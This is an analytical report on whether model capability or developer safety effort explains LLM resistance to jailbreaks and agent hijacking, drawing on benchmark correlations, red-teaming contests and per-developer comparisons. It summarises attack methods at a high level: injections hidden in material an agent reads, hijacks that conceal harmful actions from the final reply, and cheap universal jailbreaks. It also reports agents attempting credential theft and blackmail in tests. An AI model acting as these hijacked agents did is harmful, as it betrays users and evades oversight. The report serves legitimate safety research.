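| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| It copes with sentences written to fool language models | ANLI | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| People would prefer its answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| It treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
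| Its confidence matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| It resists jailbreaks (three kinds) | HarmBench | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| It does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge or understanding.

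More capable models do much better on ANLI, a collection of sentences that misled the best language models of their day, but the same models were no better than less capable ones at resisting jailbreaks. Understanding a misleading sentence is evidently a different skill from refusing a disguised harmful request. This is evidence against the argument that a truly intelligent system would not fall for a crude trick.

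The negative jailbreak correlations suggest that more capable models were slightly easier to attack, but the evidence is weak. With 26 models, a correlation, positive or negative, has to be stronger than about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and only one of the three was. Weak models can also look safe because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether agents carry out harmful jobs and counts a failed attempt as safe. In a later comparison of 18 models on this test, the safest was a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

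Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, where they also measured jailbreak resistance in a larger group of models. They sent each model 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak templates, and measured capability with tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science. In their first 21 models, the correlation between capability and resistance was 0.08. When they added newer models, for a total of 41 from 12 developers, the correlation rose to 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60.

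This time the correlation was positive, but capability still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the models' ranking (0.34² ≈ 0.12). The increase from 0.08 could be due to chance. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a popular capability rating and safety, although it measures models' propensity for dangerous actions rather than their resistance to attackers.

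### Two contests between people and agents

The most widely cited figure on this question comes from a public contest. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how contestants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools and a set of rules, and won money for making the agents break those rules. One agent looked up medical records and had to keep each patient's records private. Another sold insulin and had to respect a legal price limit of $35 a vial. The contestants did not know which company's model they were attacking.

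Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks, replayed them on 19 models and plotted the success rates against the models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They found a "non-negligible negative correlation", meaning attacks worked somewhat less often on more capable models, but considered it too inconsistent to rely on. For example, GPT-4.5 was far more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

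The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave an R² of 0.097 for this relationship, meaning that a straight line based on GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success. The equivalent correlation is −0.31.

Gray Swan then held a second contest, on agent hijacking, and CAISI's 2026 findings are based on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

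| | Rule-breaking contest | Hijacking contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models compared on GPQA | 19 | 13 |
| Correlation of GPQA with attack success | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | −0.67 to 0.17 | −0.74 to 0.29 |

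I calculated the intervals, assuming for the first contest that the institute used all 19 models. They are wide because there are few models. The first contest's data are compatible with no relationship, but also with a true correlation of −0.67, which would mean capability accounts for 45% of the variation. The two contests found the same correlation, but they are only partly independent evidence because Gray Swan ran both and many of the models came from the same companies.

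In the hijacking contest, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. A Google model and a Moonshot model had almost the same GPQA score, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that resistance depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on its capability.

CAISI, which helped to design the analysis, wrote more cautiously that resistance "did not correlate uniformly with model capability". The qualification matters because resistance to hijacking increased with capability across Anthropic's three models. With only three models, though, there is a one-in-six probability of getting that order by chance.

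The capability scores may not describe the models as the contestants attacked them. Gray Swan switched reasoning off for most of the models in the hijacking contest, while the GPQA scores came from outside sources. If those sources tested some of the models with reasoning on, the mismatch would make any real correlation look weaker.

### The institute's judgement about effort

The UK AI Security Institute also drew a causal conclusion, writing that how well a system withstands misuse seems to be "determined mostly by the effort and resource invested" in its defences. The low R² supports only the claim that capability is not the main factor. For the claim that effort and resources matter most, the institute relied mainly on what its testers had seen while trying to break companies' systems.

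The institute's most striking example concerns two leading systems released six months apart. An expert searched each system for a universal jailbreak that would make it answer requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, such as new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

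Companies chose to build those layers, so the example fits the effort hypothesis well. But it involves only two systems, which the institute doesn't name, in one of the most heavily defended subject areas. Some of the gap also reflects what attackers already knew, because the first expert could use a published weakness and the second could not. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as happening "between model generations", which suggests a general trend that two systems cannot establish. The institute also found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

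The institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, so it probably knows more than most outsiders about how seriously each company takes the problem, which makes its judgement valuable. However, it publishes no measure of effort, such as spending, staff time or the number of attacks used in training, and it says its report is not meant to compare companies. Readers therefore can't check whether the companies that invested more had better safeguards.

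### How effort can make capability look protective

An invented example shows how easily a set of models can give the wrong answer. Suppose that resistance to attack depends only on safety effort, according to the formula

resistance = 20 + 0.6 × effort.

Suppose that capability has no effect on resistance to attack, and that richer companies build more capable models and also spend more on safety. Models A, B and C come from three such companies, each richer than the last. Model D is as capable as model C, but the company that built it spends little on safety.

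| Model | Capability | Effort | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 80 | 90 | 74 |
| D | 80 | 15 | 29 |

Across models A, B and C alone, capability predicts resistance almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99. The best-fitting line rises by 1.05 points of resistance for each point of capability, although the true effect of capability is zero. Wealth confounds the relationship because it raises capability and, through effort, resistance. Adding the lightly tuned model D lowers R² to 0.17.

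The formula stayed the same and only the sample changed. R² depends as much on which models are sampled as on what makes them resistant. A study could find a high R² if it covered only a few careful companies, and a low one if it included more lightly tuned models.

A low R² does not prove that safety effort causes the differences in resistance either. R² would still be 0.17 if D scored 29 because its filter had broken down, or because the testers happened to choose attacks that worked well against it. In the first contest, GPQA scores left 90% of the variation unexplained, and that 90% includes the effects of safety effort, training methods, the attackers' luck and any other differences among the models.

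Capability could also have opposite effects on resistance that cancel out, leaving an overall correlation close to zero. A more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised request, as LatchBio's biology tests of Grok 4.6 suggest, but also better at following an attacker's complicated instructions. A comparison limited to leading models that all do well on GPQA provides little evidence about how they differ from much weaker ones.

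### When capability leads to effort

In the invented example, a company's wealth explains why capable models get more safety work. A developer may also add safeguards because its model has become dangerous. Effort would then be a mediator, meaning that capability leads to effort, which leads to resistance.

Suppose that developers set their effort by the rule effort = 1.75 × capability − 50. Models with capabilities of 40, 60 and 80 would then receive 20, 55 and 90 units of effort, which is close to the figures for A, B and C. Substituting this rule into the first formula gives

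resistance = 20 + 0.6 × (1.75 × capability − 50) = 1.05 × capability − 10.

Each extra point of capability now causes 1.05 more points of resistance, but only because developers respond to it. The three models' scores are almost the same as before, so we can't tell from them whether effort is a mediator or merely accompanies capability because rich companies can afford both. If developers respond to danger, a company's next, more capable model will also be more resistant, except at companies like D's, which don't respond. The extra capability won't make the model any harder to attack if wealth explains the pattern.

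Developers have more reason to protect more capable models, because an attacker who jailbreaks one gets more useful help. Ren and colleagues' results for WMDP show that knowledge useful for making weapons rises steeply with general capability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in tests of 28 jailbreaks on five models, the more capable models lost less accuracy under attack on four of five benchmarks.

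Some companies have clearly responded to such dangers, as Z.ai and Moonshot did when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro became skilled at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's findings in biology also fit this explanation. In mid-2024, models it tested outperformed human experts at solving laboratory problems for the first time, and it later saw safeguards against biological misuse improve most. However, the institute offers an additional reason for that progress, which is that requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary users.

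If effort is partly a mediator, capability and effort aren't competing explanations for some companies, because capability prompts the effort. This doesn't show that capability protects a model by itself, but it affects how to analyse the data. Comparing only models with equal effort would remove the part of capability's influence that works through developers' decisions, leaving its direct effect. That is the right figure for judging whether an unprotected model gets safer as it improves, but not for predicting how resistant the leading companies' next models will be.

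### Comparing models from the same developer

Regression with developer effects could remove some of the confounding. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this method on 809 models to find out how much of their capability came from computing power and how much from the companies that made them. The same approach to safety would estimate

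resistance = a + b × capability + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect accounts for progress shared by the whole industry, such as published defences. The developer effect accounts for anything about a company that stays the same across its models, including its home country and its general attitude to safety. The estimate of b therefore comes from comparing more and less capable models from the same company. If b were close to zero, differences in capability would not explain why some of a company's models are harder to attack than others.

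Wang, Han and colleagues compared models from the same developer within their set of 41. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance ran from 0.64 to 0.80 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, but was −0.40 at Google, Meta and Mistral. The average was 0.26. The first three companies may have protected their more capable models better while the other three didn't, but the samples are tiny. Google, Meta and Mistral had four models each, and with four models a correlation of −0.40 or lower comes up by chance more than a third of the time.

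The differences between developers were much clearer. Among 33 models from seven developers, Wang, Han and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for 57% of the variation in jailbreak resistance that remained after adjusting for capability. Leaving out any one developer gave estimates between 41% and 69%. They also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, where the developer accounted for 34% of the remaining variation. This is some of the best evidence that resistance depends on who builds a model. They warn that the evidence isn't causal, because their tests of knowledge may miss other abilities, such as skill at acting as an agent.

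Developer effects also have limits that more data would not remove. They combine a company's safety effort with its training methods, its experience and any filters on its service, and the regression cannot separate these. It also assumes that a company's effect is the same for all its models. Mertens and colleagues, studying capability, found that a single company could train two models whose efficiency in using computing power differed by a factor of more than 40. Safety can also vary within a company. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop may have come from the choice of attacks, because nobody had written any of them for the newer model.

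Removing the differences between companies or models can also remove the differences a researcher wants to study. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and found that, across the 100 combinations, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. A model with an unusually high knowledge score in German, for example, was not unusually safe in that language. But subtracting each model's average also removes the overall gap between strong and weak models, so the result does not show that this gap is irrelevant to safety.

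Gray Swan has since repeated the hijacking contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Combining the rounds would give more models per developer and a better estimate of b. But if a company's safety work grew as its models became more capable, the regression would still attribute some of the effect of that work to capability. Separating the two effects would require a record of the safety work done on each model, such as the hours staff spent attacking it before release or the number of attacks in its training data. Developers unwilling to publish those figures could share them confidentially with the UK AI Security Institute.

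## What the cases have in common and where they differ

There are no public records of the safety work behind each model, so the best way to narrow down explanations for poor safety scores is to compare individual models. If two models share a supposed cause but only one scores poorly, that cause alone cannot explain the poor score.

The table lists ten models. The tests used different requests, attacks and scoring, so a higher number in one row does not mean the model is weaker than one in another row. A dash means there is no comparable result.

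| Model | Developer | Weights | Capability at release | Evidence of safety effort | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek, China | Open | Close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding | 106,000 safety-labelled prompts; safety reward only late in training | DeepSeek: 25% unsafe answers | Cisco: answered 50 of 50 requests | CAISI: tried to steal login codes in 37% of tests |
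| R1-0528 | DeepSeek, China | Open | Level with gpt-oss | — | — | CAISI: answered 94% | CAISI: 12 times as likely as US frontier models |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Open | About eight months behind the US frontier | No published safety framework | FAR.AI: refused all | FAR.AI: 98–100% of attacks worked | — |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | Closed | Claimed top scores on leading benchmarks | Very small safety team; simple filters added after release | — | NeuralTrust: 30–67% of attacks worked, depending on subject | — |
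| Grok 4.5 | xAI, US | Closed | Slightly behind the US leaders | Published safety document | — | FAR.AI: universal jailbreak for $58 | — |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | Open | Level with R1-0528 | Tests of how dangerous retraining could make it | — | CAISI: answered at most about 32% | — |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta, US | Open | — | Left safeguards to other developers | — | Chang and colleagues: 87% of multi-turn attacks worked | — |
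| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral, France | Open | — | Stated that it had no moderation mechanisms | — | Chang and colleagues: 93% of multi-turn attacks worked | — |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Open | Level with V4 Pro | At least ten safety staff | CAISI: refused most hacking requests but no exploit tasks | CAISI: still refused most hacking requests | CAISI: no public attack worked |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open | Successor to K3, which came close to the US leaders | Removed hacking data from training | FAR.AI: answered 0.3% | FAR.AI: answered up to 99.4% | — |

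Most of these models were easy to jailbreak. They did much better on direct requests, at least by 2026, when V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost everything that FAR.AI asked for openly. The hijacking column is mostly empty, so the cases provide much less evidence about agents.

### Rival explanations

In the table, R1-0528 was about as capable as gpt-oss, and V4 Pro was about as capable as GLM-5.2. In each pair, one model resisted attacks better, although CAISI was cautious about GLM-5.2. Grok 4.5 was only slightly less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI found it at least 240 times cheaper to break. Capability helps with some safety tasks, such as recognising a disguised biological hazard, but it is not enough to protect a model from jailbreaks.

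Nationality is a poor explanation because companies from the same country got very different results, as OpenAI and xAI did in the US and Z.ai and DeepSeek did in China. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. One company each from the US (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral) got a failing grade. Mistral came last, although the institute considers the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation.

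Regulation can make companies behave alike when it requires something specific. A 2025 Chinese standard requires labels on AI-generated text, and the Future of Life Institute says all three Chinese companies in its index label it. Of the six American and European companies, only Google has a watermark for text. Jailbreak resistance varies much more than labelling among the Chinese companies, so China's existing rules probably don't explain it. A specific rule about jailbreaks might have more effect.

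Whether a model's weights are open does not explain the results either. Gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 have open weights and resisted common attacks fairly well, while Grok 4.5 is closed and took little effort to break. Releasing the weights may still limit how well a developer can defend a model. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but about as fast as closed ones with weak defences.

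Developers who plan to publish a model's weights do not always do less safety work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had retrained gpt-oss on biological and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

Reasoning training may have contributed to R1's failure, since a smaller model distilled from R1 became much safer when researchers made it skip its chain of thought. But gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 are also reasoning models, and they did fairly well. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large-2 are not reasoning models, yet multi-turn attacks succeeded against them more often than against any other model in Chang and colleagues' study.

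A small budget could plausibly explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards, but not those of xAI or Google, whose models FAR.AI broke for less than $300 each. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but it is a less clear counterexample than that figure suggests. According to CAISI, the company was worth $7 billion when it listed on the stock market in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, which would have made it easier to raise money. Some safety training is also cheap. Researchers retrained small versions of R1 in less than an hour and made them much safer on direct harmful requests. Money may matter more for resisting new jailbreaks, which takes repeated adversarial training.

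Haste is harder to rule out, especially at xAI. Musk told its staff in February 2026 that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He reorganised the company into four areas, none devoted to safety, though each may have had its own safety staff. Haste could explain why xAI apparently released Grok 4 without basic filters on some dangerous subjects. It is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek, which had 15 months between R1 and V4 Pro and still released a model that almost every attack succeeded against.

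When haste explains light safety tuning, developer priorities largely do too, because a company that releases a model before finishing its safeguards has decided that the release date matters more than the safeguards.

Since these explanations are weakened, low safety effort is the most likely main cause of the poor results. Other causes could include differences in how much companies copy from each other. A developer that trains its model on a well-defended rival's answers may pick up the rival's refusals while doing little safety work itself. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as the US science adviser alleged, some of Kimi's good behavior on direct requests may come from Anthropic's safety work. Any copying evidently did not give Kimi K3.1 Pro much resistance to jailbreaks.

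### Limits of the natural experiment

These cases are only loosely natural experiments, because developers chose how much safety work to do. A company that neglects safety may also have poorer training data or less experienced engineers, and either could lower its models' scores.

The ten models in the table also come from only seven developers, so the cases are not all independent. DeepSeek presumably reuses staff, data and methods from one model to the next, so three failures by DeepSeek models are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

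The choice of cases is a more serious problem, because R1 and Grok became famous partly by failing safety tests. Suppose companies release 20 capable, lightly tuned models, and half of them fail a jailbreak test. If researchers and journalists report every failure but only one in five of the passes, the public will hear about ten failures and two passes. The failure rate will appear to be 83% instead of 50%.

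Studies that choose models for reasons unrelated to their safety record avoid most of this bias. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly by their models' capability and continued investment, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. Chang and colleagues tested one open-weight model from each of eight developers. Their results still showed large differences between companies, so news coverage of failures doesn't fully explain the differences.

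Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro come closest to a matched pair, but some difference between the two companies other than safety effort could explain why one model was more resistant. The retraining experiments on R1 avoid that problem, but they can't show why DeepSeek trained R1 as it did.

### Measuring effort without test scores

Inferring a developer's effort from its test scores would be circular, so the effort hypothesis needs a separate measure. The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt at one. It covers 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and the sharing of information. One domain, Current Harms, relies heavily on safety benchmarks, which makes the overall score partly circular. Since the overall score is the average of the six domain scores, removing that domain gives

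score without Current Harms = (6 × overall score − Current Harms score) / 5.

The institute publishes domain scores only as letter grades, each covering a range of scores, so the result is also a range. The table compares this result with the number of technical safety papers each company published from 2023 to May 2026 and with two test results from the index. AIR-Bench measures how many of 5,694 harmful requests a model refuses. Agent Red Teaming measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Meta is missing because the index has no test scores for its model.

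| Company | Model tested | Score without Current Harms | Safety papers | Requests refused (AIR-Bench) | Successful attacks (Agent Red Teaming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.59–2.65 | 46 | 86% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28–2.34 | 28 | 93% | 41.5% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.95–2.01 | 40 | 77% | 68.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.64–0.78 | 0 | 77% | 90.1% |
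| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 0.66–0.72 | 0 | 94% | 75.8% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.64–0.70 | 4 | 86% | — |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.36–0.42 | 0 | 78% | 90.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.26–0.40 | 0 | 40% | 90.9% |

Companies with better scores for their safety practices also had agents that were harder to attack. Across the seven companies with both figures, the rank correlation is about 0.9, which would rarely happen by chance. The correlation between safety practices and refusing direct requests is weaker, between 0.25 and 0.6 depending on where the true scores fall within their ranges. This may be because it is easier to train a model to refuse plainly worded requests than to resist attacks.

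Much of the correlation comes from the gap between the three leading American companies and the rest. Those three also have more money than most of the others and generally more capable models, so this comparison has the same confounders as the studies of capability. The graders may also have marked a company down for its practices after seeing poor test results.

Below the top three, the index is much less useful. Without Current Harms, xAI and Z.ai score about the same, although attacks on agents worked more often on Grok than on GLM. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, had ranked xAI slightly above Z.ai overall. Alibaba got a D− overall even though its model did as well as GPT-5.5 on HarmBench.

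The index relies mostly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Some of the index's indicators also have little to do with jailbreaks, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

Paper counts and published frameworks are even rougher measures. Google published more safety papers than OpenAI, but its model was easier to attack. The counted papers concern extreme risks, and a company can publish excellent research without using it to protect its products. xAI has published a safety framework and Z.ai has not, but the experts found no procedure in xAI's framework linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

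The number of safety staff fits the results better. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, around the time it released Grok 4, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in 2026, around the time it released GLM-5.2, that its Safety Center had at least ten technical staff, whose work included preventing jailbreaks.

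The comparison is still loose. The xAI figure comes from two anonymous sources and the Z.ai figure from the company itself, and the teams may have done different work. There is no equivalent figure for DeepSeek, and the index does not cover Moonshot.

### Priorities and ability

A developer may want strong safeguards but lack the staff, data or methods to build them. Poor test results can come from a lack of interest or a lack of ability, so telling the two apart requires evidence about what the developer knew and tried.

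For xAI in 2025, priorities are the more likely explanation. A former employee said Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model and saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders, for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The Washington Post reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images.

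The accounts agree that people had told management about safety problems. If the accounts are accurate, management's ignorance was not the main obstacle. However, former employees may have grievances, and the warnings at X were about images, not jailbreaks.

xAI's response once those images had caused a scandal is harder to interpret. In early January 2026 it blamed users, but less than two weeks later it announced technical restrictions. The Independent reports that the company promised to block sexualized images of real people in countries where they would be illegal. Journalists then found that the separate Grok app could still create such images, the Future of Life Institute notes. xAI could evidently act quickly under pressure, but the incomplete fix could reflect either a lack of skill or a lack of interest.

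Neglecting safety can also reduce a company's ability to improve it later. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, was leaving, and that half of the 12 founders had gone. A company with a tiny safety team and few experienced people can't build strong safeguards quickly, even if its managers decide to prioritize safety.

DeepSeek's case is more ambiguous. Zhejiang University and Huawei set out to make R1 safer, but their version blocked only 40% of disguised requests, which suggests that wanting a safer model is not enough. But a publicly posted jailbreak for V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Training against a known attack requires no new method, so DeepSeek probably either did not look for such attacks or did not consider this one worth fixing.

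The ability to do safety work is not enough either. Google has many safety researchers and a long record of published work, but FAR.AI still found Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards easy to break.

A better test would be to tell several developers privately about the same weakness and measure how long each takes to fix it. A developer that tried for months and failed would lack the ability to fix it, while one that ignored the warning and then fixed the weakness within days of bad publicity would have had the ability but not made it a priority.

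### Low refusal as a design choice

Some people see a low refusal rate as a legitimate choice, especially for open or research models. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that models with lighter safeguards appeal to people who want to study or customise them. A company that makes software for toxicologists needs different limits from one that makes a homework app, so both may prefer to start with a permissive model and add their own. Musk made a different argument for Grok 3, which had fewer guardrails than some rivals. According to Fortune (2025), he said this made it "maximally truth-seeking".

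Frequent refusals have a drawback. GLM-5.1 refused the largest share of harmful requests on AIR-Bench but scored only 46% on XSTest, where refusing harmless requests also lowers the score. Every other model in the Future of Life Institute's comparison scored at least 75%. Refusals are also less useful in open-weight models, where anyone can cheaply remove them.

This defence works better for direct requests than for jailbreaks. A developer that wants its model to answer a request has no reason to train it to refuse. V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost all of FAR.AI's direct requests but answered similar ones when jailbroken, so their developers presumably did not intend those answers.

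Leaving safeguards to others works only if they add them, and the potential victims of misuse have no say in whether that happens. DeepSeek and xAI also offered their models directly to the public, so they could not leave all the safeguards to another company.

The argument that users can remove refusals from open models is stronger. Refusals in these models mainly deter casual misuse, and a developer might do more good by spending its effort elsewhere. For example, OpenAI measured how dangerous gpt-oss could become after retraining, and Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. A developer could do a lot of this kind of work and still release a model that refuses very little.

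A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a developer put little effort into safety if the developer has explained its choice and taken other precautions. Mistral was open about Large-2's lack of moderation, but Chang and colleagues found no sign of other safety work in its technical documentation.
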